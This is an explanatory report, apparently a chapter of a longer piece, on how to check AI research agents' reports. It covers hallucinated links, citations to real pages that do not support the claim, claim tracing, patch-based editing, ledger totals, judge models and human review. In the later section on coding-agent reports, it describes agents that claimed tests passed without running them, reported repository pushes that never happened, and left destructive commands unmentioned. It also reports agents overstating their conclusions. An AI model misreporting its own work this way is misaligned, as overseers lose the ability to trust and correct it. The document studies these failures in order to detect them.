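Some citations fail because the cited source does not exist. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of investment reports, describes an agent that gave the correct price, $35 billion, for the software company Synopsys's purchase of Ansys. But the agent cited a web address that had never existed, according to the Wayback Machine, a web archive.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (April 2026) tested the web addresses that ten systems cited in answers to research questions. They looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine and treated it as hallucinated if the archive had no copy, or as a real page since removed if it did. Depending on the system, 5 to 18% of the addresses were dead and 3 to 13% were hallucinated.

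The two deep research agents hallucinated 10.7% of the web addresses they gave, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. The difference is due to Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, which supplied almost three quarters of the addresses in its group and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight search models. Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, but this is doubtful because a real page that the archive never saved also counts as hallucinated.

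The correction tool, urlhealth, is 83 lines of code that sorts addresses into live, dead, probably hallucinated and unknown. Three models could call it while answering 435 questions and replace any address that failed. Dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The true figures are probably one or two percentage points higher, because the tool could not classify 10 to 20% of the addresses, and 11% of a sample of these were dead. Addresses often went unclassified because websites block automated visits. The model also has to act on the tool's results. GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers did not work.

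urlhealth tests only whether a page exists. It would approve the footbridge briefing's link to the council's budget paper, because there is such a paper.

### Real pages that do not support the claim

*Deep FinResearch Bench* also describes a report that gave February 2024 as the date Britain's competition authority closed an investigation of Amazon. The report cited the official case page, which gives the date as 3 November.

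Errors of this kind seem to be much more common than dead links. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on research questions. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims that cited them. When the researchers let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

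The absolute rates are probably too pessimistic. The rule about earlier uncited sentences assigns some claims to sources the writer never meant for them, and the judge counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The topic check read only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the fact check did too, it missed any support further down. *Deep FinResearch Bench* found that citations failed to verify 10 to 20% of claims, a much lower failure rate.

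Numbers are hard to trace because the same value can appear in several places. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined scientific papers by AI agents whose working files were public, and labelled 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A simple program that looks for the number anywhere in the files accepted 87 to 95% of these misattributed values. A search for "4.2 million" in the council's budget paper might similarly find the cost of resurfacing a road when the claim is about something else.

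Alfaqeeh and colleagues' own checker also tests whether the words around a number identify the right result. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 claims it certified (92%). But it certified only 23% of all claims, and the annotators could also trace most of the claims it didn't certify (57% in one sample and 72% in another). A language model with the same evidence confirmed more of the correct claims, but it accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. The team therefore recommends sending an unconfirmed claim to a person instead of treating it as false.

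### When the source is itself a summary

A claim can also be wrong even when a real source fully supports it, if that source is an intermediate summary that distorted the original. Suppose the compacted record on the footbridge had read "Confirmed replacement cost: 4.2 million". The sub-agent would have reported a confirmed cost, and the lead agent would have written "The confirmed cost of replacement is 4.2 million." That sentence would pass a check against the sub-agent's report, because the two agree.

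Checking a claim against a summary of its source is convenient because the summary is short and already at hand. *ScientistOne* (2026), a system that carries out research on its own, verifies a citation by asking a model whether the cited paper's abstract supports the claim. This check will pass an overly broad claim if the abstract states the result just as broadly, and it may reject a correct detail that appears only in the full text.

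Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, avoid the problem by following each claim through all the intermediate texts to the original. They represent a job as a graph in which each text is a node, with arrows leading to it from the texts that the model had as input. The check begins with the direct inputs of the final report. A language model selects the sentences that bear on the claim and returns their numbers, and software discards any number that matches no sentence, so the model cannot make up evidence. After a verdict, the procedure moves one step back and repeats the check. For the invented claim about the bridge, the verdicts would be these:

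| Text | Does it support "confirmed cost of 4.2 million"? |
|---|---|
| Sub-agent's report | Yes |
| Compacted record | Yes |
| Sub-agent's note ("provisional estimate") | No |
| Feasibility study, page 31 | No |

The error probably arose in the compacted record, the last text that still supported the claim. The procedure widens its search after each negative verdict, because the model may have overlooked the right sentence, and stops only after a set number of negative verdicts in a row.

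Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on summaries of 22 books and on answers drawn from 1,479 news articles, and it detected unsupported claims better than the methods they compared it with. VeriTrail works only if the system being checked has kept every intermediate text. They found no existing dataset that included all of these texts, so they built their own.

### Finding the agent that introduced an error

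In their August 2026 study, Hirsch and colleagues check each agent's output only against its own input, which they assume to be correct. This requires far less reading than comparing the output with hundreds of web pages.

To trace a faulty sentence in the final report, the software starts with the lead agent and searches its input for passages that support the sentence. If they don't fully support the sentence, the lead agent has hallucinated. If they do, the software looks for three citation errors: the agent relied on input that had no citation, left its own sentence without one, or copied only some of the citations it needed. If it finds none of these, it moves to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and repeats the checks. It stops when it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

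Human annotators agreed with the software's choice of supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences. If each step of a trace is right 75% of the time and the mistakes are independent, a trace through two agents is right about 56% of the time (0.75²).

The method attributed many of the errors in the final reports to each system's lead agent: most of them for AI-Q, 52.6% for MS-Agent, and all of them for TrajectoryKit. The lead agents in AI-Q and MS-Agent mostly made citation errors. TrajectoryKit, which uses the small model gpt-oss-20b throughout, mostly invented content, and often cited a page for a precise statistic that the page did not contain.

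These shares probably overstate the lead agents' responsibility, because the search begins with the lead agent and stops at the first error. If a sub-agent invents a claim and the lead agent then drops the citation, the method attributes the error only to the lead agent. The diagnosis was still useful. Telling AI-Q's lead agent not to use information without citations raised the share of claims supported by their citations by about five percentage points, and so did replacing the sub-agents' notes with excerpts.

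Claims would be easier to trace if each one came with its source. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes through five steps, each done by a small language model. At each step, the model had to write a "verified summary" for the next, although it had nothing to verify the claim with. When the models passed on plain text, the claim kept its meaning in 62.7% of cases if one model did all five steps, and in 31.3% if five different models did. When they passed on a record of the claim with its source, evidence, support status and history, it kept its meaning in 97.0% and 95.7% of cases, respectively.

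The form of the record may explain much of this gain, since a model is probably more likely to copy a claim when filling in a field for it than when writing a summary. The experiment did not separate the two effects. The record doesn't verify anything, but the last agent can see from it that the claim never had support.

### What it costs to check a report

In February 2026, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argued that checking becomes the bottleneck once agents can write reports in minutes. They call a research agent auditable if an independent reviewer can verify its claims with

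E_verify ≪ E_generate

that is, with far less effort than it took to produce them. The reviewer may use only the report, the cited sources and a graph that links each claim to its evidence. Their main example of failure is The AI Scientist, a system that presented a training method as more efficient although the method had increased computing costs. Reviewers had to spend hours reading code and logs to establish this, about as long as the research itself would have taken them.

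Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to a source |
| Provenance soundness | Share of citations whose source really supports the claim |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of the conflicts between sources that the report points out |
| Audit effort | Average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim |

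Current tools are far from making it practical to trace every claim in a whole report. Annotators in the study by Hirsch and colleagues needed about ten minutes per sentence, even though the software had already gathered the relevant inputs. At that rate, a report with 200 claims would take about 33 hours. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact* that a single difficult claim can take an expert hours.

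Automatic checking is faster but still expensive. DeepFact-Eval, an agent built by Huang and colleagues, searches the wider literature as well as the cited sources. With GPT-4.1, it judged 83.4% of claims correctly at $1.16 each. When it checked ten related claims together, the cost fell to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76.3%. At those rates, checking 200 claims would cost $232 with about 33 wrong verdicts, or $42 with about 47. Even if the report had cost $5 to write, checking it would cost at least eight times as much. Newer models may be cheaper for the same accuracy, but they also make writing cheaper, so the ratio of checking cost to writing cost may not fall.

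Some narrow checks do meet the standard. Testing a link takes very little computation, and the number checker by Alfaqeeh and colleagues runs without a language model. Rasheed and colleagues expect that software could check a graph of claims and evidence in milliseconds per claim. That is realistic for checking whether a claim has a link to a source, but a person or a model still has to read the source to judge whether it supports the claim.

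Writing effort is also an odd measure of auditability, because if agents became ten times cheaper to run, every existing report would count as less auditable even though its text hadn't changed. It matters more to the council whether checking the briefing takes less time than researching the bridge itself. At ten minutes per claim, checking may save little time.

### Errors that leave no claim to trace

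Tracing starts from what a report contains, so it cannot detect an omission. The first footbridge briefing never mentioned maintenance, so a checker would have had no claim about it to look up. Some safeguards create omissions. *ScientistOne* automatically drops claims that its writing agent has marked as unsourced, which improves the citation scores but may remove a true and important point.

One-sided selection is almost as hard to detect. Huang and colleagues point out that a cited source may support a claim and still be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. In October 2026, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett measured a related problem in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. For each main conclusion in a report, one agent searched all the cited documents for support, and another searched them for evidence that limits or contradicts the conclusion. A judge then rated how far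 the conclusion overstated the evidence as a whole on a scale of 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as material overstatement.

All seven systems materially overstated at least 22% of their conclusions on each of four sets of questions. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 45 to 54% of its conclusions, and Gemini Deep Research for 85 to 93%. The true rates may be lower, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's material ratings in a sample. Even so, this is a serious problem for ordinary tracing, which would pass many of these conclusions because some cited passage supports them.

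Agents overstate conclusions partly because they often cite pages they have not opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on the short excerpts in search results. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match their conclusions to the evidence, the share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone helped much less.

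This method covers only documents that the report cites. If the footbridge briefing never cites the feasibility study, the second agent will not read page 31.

Tracing claims back to their sources cannot reveal that an instruction was lost. The council's request to mark provisional figures is not a claim about the bridge, so it is not on the list of claims. A strict judge who had the study might object that the briefing omits the word "provisional", but would not know that the council had asked for it. A checker can find such losses only by starting from the original documents and instructions and looking for each item in the report.

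## Automatic comparison with the original

Comparing a long text with its original is slow if a model has reworded every sentence, and much easier if the model was allowed to change only a few lines.

### Patches and rollback

*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that limits each edit of a scientific paper to a range of up to 40 lines. The model sees the paper with numbered lines and returns a single command that names the range and gives the replacement text. A program makes the replacement and leaves all other lines unchanged.

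The new version must then pass two tests. The first converts the source file into a PDF and searches the conversion log for serious errors, because the converter often produces a PDF even from a faulty file. The second checks that every citation already exists in the paper or its bibliography, and that every reported result appears in the experiment log. If the new version fails either test, the program restores the last version that passed.

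Yang planted eight kinds of fault in 24 short papers, which gave 192 repair jobs. Prepared patches always left an unrelated sentence about "12 layers" intact, while a simulated rewrite of the whole block always changed the number to 16. This contrast proves little, because Yang wrote the simulated rewrite to make that change.

The runs in which a model wrote the patches are more informative. Qwen3.7-plus produced an acceptable patch in 75% of jobs. All 48 failures occurred because the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format does not allow. When the prompt explained how to turn such lines into comments, acceptance rose to 100%. The share of accepted patches that counted as repairs fell from 94% to 85%, but mostly because the scoring program still found a faulty command inside a comment, where it does no harm. Kimi K2.6 had 87.5% of its patches accepted with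 the same prompt, and most of its failures involved a different kind of fault.

When PatchWrite rejects a patch, it rewrites the whole section, which brings back the original risk. Its tests can also miss a real citation or number used in the wrong place. In one run, the model replaced an invented citation with a real one from the bibliography that belonged to a different claim, and the patch passed. Two swapped results would also pass, since both numbers are in the log. The papers were very short, and Yang is affiliated with the writing platform that uses the system.

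Line numbers shift whenever an edit adds or removes lines. In *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift*, Hsu and Lu (2026) instead have the model identify a passage by copying it word for word. The copied text must occur exactly once in the document. The model can then replace the passage, delete it or insert something after it. To add "excluding maintenance" after "4.2 million" in a briefing that gives the figure three times, the model would have to quote more of the sentence.

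Hsu and Lu used these operations to revise a customer-service agent's standing instructions ten times. The agent then succeeded in all three attempts on 66.1% of test tasks, compared with 19.1% when a model wrote out the full instructions after each revision. A version with the same patches but no separate check for contradictions and duplicates reached only 24.8%, so patching alone explains little of the gain. The experiment covered one agent model in one field.

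A patch also helps only if the model changes every place that needs changing. The format in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) allows several patches in one response, for example to rename a parameter and update its later uses. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?*, found that access to the intact original helped models write the new content, but they still had trouble choosing where to put it.

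Patches work best for isolated corrections and help little with tasks that require moving every entry, such as splitting a ledger. In *Reviser* (2026), a study of very small models, the model that rewrote whole texts changed wording it should have kept when removing bias, but it was better at correcting grammar.

### Text differences and structure

A text comparison program, or diff, lists the lines an edit added and removed. If the council asked only for a paragraph on maintenance, a diff would immediately show that the word "provisional" had disappeared from another paragraph. But if the agent had reworded the whole briefing, the diff would mark nearly every line, and someone would have to read both versions in full.

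Parsers like those in DELEGATE-52 avoid this problem by comparing the content of entries instead of their wording or order, but they can detect changes only in the parts they read. *The Last Mile Is the File* gives examples from spreadsheets. On the paper's 50 easiest tasks, OpenAI's Codex made every requested change, but eight of its files failed because a hidden worksheet had become visible. On a harder task, the agent WorkBuddy reportedly gave the correct average but replaced the formula with a fixed number, so the average would no longer update when the data changed. Comparing only the displayed values would have missed both changes.

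The researchers also tested the checking program on the easiest tasks. It accepted 50 correct files and rejected 50 unchanged files and 50 that contained the requested change plus an unrelated one. Anyone who writes a comparison program can run the same three tests with little effort.

### Totals that must stay the same

An invariant is a quantity that a correct edit leaves unchanged. Sorting a ledger preserves the number of entries and their total, and so does splitting it, as long as all the resulting files are counted together. Converting the ledger to euros multiplies the total by the exchange rate, apart from rounding. If an invariant changes, something is wrong, but an edit can preserve it and still be wrong.

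Suppose an agent reformats this short ledger and puts two amounts in each other's place:

| Entry | Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train ticket | Travel | 312.50 | 48.20 |
| Printer paper | Office | 48.20 | 312.50 |
| Hall hire | Events | 150.00 | 150.00 |
| Stamps | Office | 27.30 | 27.30 |
| **Total** | | **538.00** | **538.00** |

The ledger still has four entries and a total of 538.00. Even a sorted list of the amounts would be identical. If δᵢ is the error in entry i, the total changes by

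δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ

A single wrong amount always changes this sum. In a swap, one error is +264.30 and the other −264.30, so they cancel.

Category totals reveal this swap, because travel falls from 312.50 to 48.20, but they would miss a swap between the paper and the stamps, which are both office costs. Another method is to multiply each amount by its line number before adding. The weighted total is 968.10 before the edit and 1,232.40 after it. This method catches every swap of two different amounts, but only if the entries stay in order. It can also fail when more amounts are wrong. If the first amount rises by 10, the second falls by 20 and the third rises by 10, the plain and weighted totals both stay the same. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes the same weakness in the checksums that protect calculations on graphics chips,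 where d weighted sums can miss some patterns of d + 1 errors.

If the original ledger is still on disk, comparing it entry by entry is simpler and finds all of these errors. Totals are most useful when the original is gone or exists only on paper. *TableVision* (Zhou and Snyder, 2026) uses the printed totals in old election registers to check software that reads the scanned pages. The best open-source reader got 99.0% of the digits right on clean pages but put only 83.7% of the numbers in the correct cells. The system accepts a column only if its entries add up exactly to the printed total. Of the 934 accepted sums that could be compared with official returns, 933 matched. But every sum still matches the printed total if the software assigns a whole column to the neighbouring candidate.

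Frequent subtotals make errors easier to locate. If a share θ of entries is wrong and there is a subtotal every R rows, a block fails with a probability of about θR, and someone must then reread all of it. The work per row is roughly

1/R + θR

which is smallest when R = 1/√θ. At the error rate that Zhou and Snyder found in general elections, 1.1 per 1,000 cells, this gives about 30 rows.

Their system never changes a number to make a total match. The same rule matters for an agent that knows the ledger must total 538.00, because it could reach that total by changing a correct entry.

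Accountants have long used such checks, and *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) recommends them because telling people to be careful has not worked. Few numbers have a built-in check, such as the last digit of an ISBN. *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* (2026) reports built-in checks in only 3 of 39,157 columns in public tables.

### Scores for overall similarity

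A general measure of similarity would avoid the work of writing a parser for every kind of document. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban and colleagues compared several such measures with their own parser-based scores on 9,851 edited documents. They also analyzed separately about 4,600 harder cases, in which the edited document was within 20% of the original's length. These cases are harder because almost any measure can detect damage when the lengths differ greatly.

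The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the harder cases matched the parsers' ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in rank that the measure captures.

| Measure | Correlation | Share captured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 rates equivalence from 0 to 100 | 0.474 | 22% |
| Overlap of characters or word sequences | about 0.40 | 16% |
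| BERTScore, which compares words by meaning in context | 0.284 | 8% |

The paper's statement that general measures capture at most a quarter of the variance applies to these harder cases. Across all the documents, GPT-5.4 had a correlation of 0.634, which corresponds to about 40% of the variance.

Overlap measures tended to score documents too low when only the wording had changed, while the model judges tended to overrate documents that looked right but contained serious errors. Overrating is the worse fault in a checker because it lets through errors that a human reader is also likely to miss.

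The parser scores are an imperfect standard because they depend on the weights the researchers chose. GPT-5.4 also had to give its judgement as a single number, and it might have done better if the prompt had asked it to list every amount that changed. Each judgement cost about half a cent, which was a problem for the benchmark but would not be for someone checking one report.

### A second model as checker

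An agent's harness can give the original and the new version to a second model to check for errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested a related method in which reviewers saw only the finished work. The 30 test pieces were code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, and contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions together found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by another company's model found 56.7%.

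Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did not differ significantly from the mixed pair, so the gain could come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, because they often make the same mistakes. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth about

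k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) the correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. By the formula, any number of judges with that correlation would be worth fewer than five. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

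*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks, but errors with a small overlap can still be correlated. If two judges are each wrong in 10% of cases, chance alone gives an overlap of about 5%, and an overlap of 16% implies a correlation of about 0.2. That is close to the correlation Hossain and colleagues found, although the actual error rates may not be 10%.

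Some of the shared errors may be mistakes or disagreements in the human labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which found similar correlations between two different kinds of judge, lists this as a possible cause. These studies measure whether judges share errors with one another, and only Song's experiment compares the writer with other reviewers. So when several judges approve a briefing, that is some evidence that it is correct, but far less than the same number of independent judges would provide. A model is most useful for finding the relevant passage in each version. A program can then compare the amounts.

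### Questions for a summary

None of the invariants above works for an ordinary summary, because even an excellent summary changes the counts, totals and wording. A sorted ledger must keep every entry, but a summary of an 80-page study should leave out most of the content. Whether it can leave out "excluding maintenance" depends on what the reader will ask, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that an agent has to finish the summary before it sees the question.

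A program can check a summary more strictly if someone decides in advance what it must contain. The council could require every cost in a note to have three fields: the amount, its status and what it covers. Software could then reject "Replacement 4.2 million" because two fields are empty. It would still have to compare completed fields with the study to check that they were correct.

A model can also check the summary's statements against the original. The system in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) splits an agent's summary into entries, retrieves evidence for each from the full record and removes the unsupported ones. This is worthwhile because agents act on what a summary contains. In 29 of 35 failed runs that the researchers traced, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific entry in the summary. But removing entries cannot restore anything that the summary left out.

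Probe questions test for omissions. Someone writes questions that can be answered from the source, and a model tries to answer them from the summary alone. Factory's *Evaluating Context Compression for AI Agents* (2025) uses four types of question, which cover specific facts, the files the agent changed, what it should do next, and what it decided earlier. In one session, an agent investigated a login error, and the model was later asked for the error code and the address where the error occurred. It gave both from Factory's summary, only the code from Anthropic's, and neither from OpenAI's.

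A model graded the answers from 0 to 5. Factory's summaries averaged 3.70, Anthropic's 3.44 and OpenAI's 3.35. Factory sells the highest-scoring product and gives no margins of error for these differences. All three methods scored low, between 2.19 and 2.45, on remembering which files the agent had used. This result is more convincing because it does not favour Factory much.

*SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores summaries without handwritten questions. It hides half of an agent's history, gives a model the summary and the other half, and asks the model to reconstruct what was hidden. A judge model scores how much it recovers and how much it invents. The researchers used these scores to train a small summarising model. An agent using its summaries scored 0.29 on a search test before the training and 0.48 after it, compared with 0.52 with the full history. The method therefore seems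 to reward useful content, but it gives no extra weight to important details, so losing the word "provisional" would barely affect the score.

Random questions have a similar weakness. If a summary has lost 5% of a document's details, 20 random questions have a 64% chance of revealing at least one loss (1 − 0.95²⁰). But if the document contains 800 details, the chance that any of the questions is about a particular detail is only 2.5%. Random questions are therefore useful for comparing summarising methods. For a single briefing, the council would do better to write its own questions about costs, including what each figure covers, and keep them from the agent until it has finished the summary.

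## What human reviewers catch and miss

Someone at the council still has to decide whether to accept the briefing. Software can show that the word "provisional" has disappeared from a sentence, but a person has to judge whether that matters. How well they judge depends heavily on what they read.

### From the finished text to the full record

A reviewer who has only the finished briefing can notice a sum that doesn't add up or a recommendation that doesn't follow, but would see nothing wrong with the sentence "Replacing the bridge will cost 4.2 million (council budget paper)." A list of changes would show what the last revision removed, but not what was already missing from the first draft. The agent's account of its work might mention the feasibility study but omit what the estimate excludes. Only the full record, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, contains page 31.

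In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much different kinds of material reveal about an agent's work. They stopped coding agents at four points in each of 37 tasks: after investigating the problem, fixing it, testing the fix and assessing the remaining risks. Models then wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened, such as which attempts had failed, and answered them using the different kinds of material.

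| What the reader had | Average score |
|---|---|
| A structured summary | 45.2% |
| All the agent's reports to the user | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record | 92.7% |

The terminal text was about four times as long as the reports. The agent itself scored 93.6% on the questions, so it could have supplied most of the missing details if asked.

The readers in this test were language models. A person with the full record would probably score lower, because few people would read all of it attentively. Many of the questions concerned details that a supervisor might not need. But on a sample of questions that two models both judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions, the gap between the reports and the full record was still 36 points. In one case, an agent working on the web framework Django discovered that a password change could cause a server error for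 some kinds of user account, but its reports did not convey this.

Two people examined 195 facts that readers had failed to recover from the reports. They estimated that the reports had mentioned 55 to 59% of such facts without enough detail and had left out 34 to 42% entirely. Adding a bare mention did not improve the scores. Adding supporting details raised them by 19 points compared with a bare mention, although the researchers could see the correct answers when they chose those details. For the council, "the cost estimate has some limitations" would be little more useful than not mentioning the limitations at all.

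### One action in eleven

Programmers often read only the report an agent writes when it finishes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 real coding sessions and compared these reports with the automatic log of the agents' actions, such as reading a file or running a command. In the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log, the report mentioned an average of 9.4% of the actions.

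Much of this result follows from how short the reports are compared with the sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover at most 7% of 59 actions. A sentence such as "I updated all twelve configuration files" would count as mentioning one action and omitting eleven. The figure measures how condensed the reports are, but not whether they leave out what a reader needs.

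The reports gave little sign of bad work. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's lines, the reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete. Reports also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it, although this comparison used only six broad types of action.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many of the agents' claims were unsupported. About 45% of the verdicts came from fixed rules, and most of the others came from a language model. To check the model, the researchers compared 99 of the claims with the logs by hand. The model had accepted 66, but the researchers accepted only 36. They agreed with the model on 55 of the 99. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the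 overall figure of 35.3% unsupported claims. Their own verdicts can't replace that figure, because they selected the 99 claims to cover the model's different verdicts.

The same model helped match claims with actions, so its mistakes also affect the one-in-eleven figure. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue, mostly correctly, that a lenient model can only make reports look more complete than they are. The model wrongly accepted 37 claims, but it also wrongly rejected 7.

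The hand-checked examples are clearer evidence. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another reported sending its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no such command. A reviewer who read only the reports would have had no reason to doubt either claim.

False reports of this kind were less common in a controlled test. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave small programming jobs to 14 agent set-ups, with 18 runs each. Software looked for runs in which an agent claimed that tests had passed without running any, failed to mention a destructive command, or edited files and reported almost nothing. Most set-ups did none of these. Gemini CLI did at least one of them in five runs and Claude Code in two. The jobs were much simpler than the work in many real sessions, so the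 agents had less to report.

### Checking a summary from memory

A reviewer who already knows the source may not reopen it. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) studied how reading an inaccurate summary after an event affects people's memory of it.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a study that first tested how accurately models summarise short videos. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised two 25-second animations, five times per animation. In both animations, a red car turned at a junction and hit a pedestrian. Each of the 20 summaries contained between 7 and 21 errors. On average, they omitted 51.6% of the central details, and 19 did not mention the collision. Twelve added something that was not in the video. The two animations were nearly identical and the researchers used a single prompt, so these results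 do not give a general error rate for video summaries, and they are even weaker evidence about document summaries.

The second half of the study was an experiment with 328 adults in the United States. Each watched one of the animations, which differed mainly in whether the road sign was a stop sign or a yield sign. One to two days later, they read an AI-written summary in which the researchers had made the sign either correct or incorrect. They then answered two-choice questions about the video.

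Of the people who had read the accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read the misleading one. The accurate summary may have caused some of this difference by repeating the right answer shortly before the test. Guessing would give about 50%, so the 44.8% could reflect either memory of the wrong sign or uncertainty. Participants otherwise remembered the video well, answering an average of 91.4% of the other 11 questions correctly, according to Ruslan Khusainov's article for the Russian site Medical Insider (2026).

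Knowing that a summary came from an AI system did not keep people from being misled. Khusainov reports that among readers of the misleading version, 46.3% answered correctly when told it came from AI and 43.4% when told it came from a professional transcriber. Since people were just as vulnerable to the error when they thought a person had written the summary, the result is not an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

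*Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that researchers question whether people can be expected to correct AI mistakes that may distort their own memory. Their results support this concern for reviewers who rely on memory. But the participants could not rewatch the video, while an engineer checking the footbridge briefing can open page 31.

Reading more actively may also help. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 432 people to test how an AI-generated police report affects people's memory of an incident they had read about the day before. Their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), reports that errors distorted memory and that two safeguards, including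 active review, partly protected against this.

### Confirming an error and finding one

There is little direct evidence on how many errors people find in agents' reports. Related experiments suggest that reviewers are useful when something directs them to a possible error, and that errors nobody points out are the greater problem.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI program that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. Researchers examined 316 possible mistakes that the program had flagged in 60 papers, confirming 263 (83%) and rejecting 53. In a separate test, the program found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. If both rates held for a report with 100 errors, a reviewer would receive about 72 warnings and could confirm 60 errors, but would get no warning about the other 40.

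Automation bias is most likely to do harm during human review. Reviewers may accept a false warning or assume that a passage is correct because the software has not flagged it. Better displays do not necessarily prevent these mistakes. In three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, summarised by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, people found basic logs of an agent's actions cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors increased their confidence more than their accuracy.

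Reviewers' attention is also limited. In a study that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also cite, four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details in what the assistant produced. In interviews, 17 developers described using spot checks and rules of thumb instead of complete reviews. These studies are too small to show how much time a reviewer needs, but they suggest that a person may approve a long report without reading all of it closely.

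Omissions are especially hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. These rates do not apply to people, but a human reviewer without the original paper would also have to know what should be there to notice a deletion.

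### How an outside reader found Deloitte's errors

A consulting firm's report to the Australian government shows what reviewers with such knowledge can catch. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind its compliance rules for welfare recipients. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, according to Fortune (2025).

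Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem and alerted the press. He had found more than a dozen invented items attributed to his colleagues, according to Accounting Times. On 22 August, a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of faulty references. In the query, which the department later released, the journalist wrote that Crawford had confirmed that the books did not exist. Rudge knew the field and the people in it, but most readers would have had to look up each title to discover this.

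The errors arose late in the work. In a letter released by the Department of Finance, Deloitte said its staff had used generative AI after completing the review and before issuing the report. They used ChatGPT and the firm's own MyAssist, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, to complete and format citations and to shorten an existing summary of a court case. Staff had supplied the full list of sources for the citations, so the prompt probably contained the information needed to avoid at least some of the errors.

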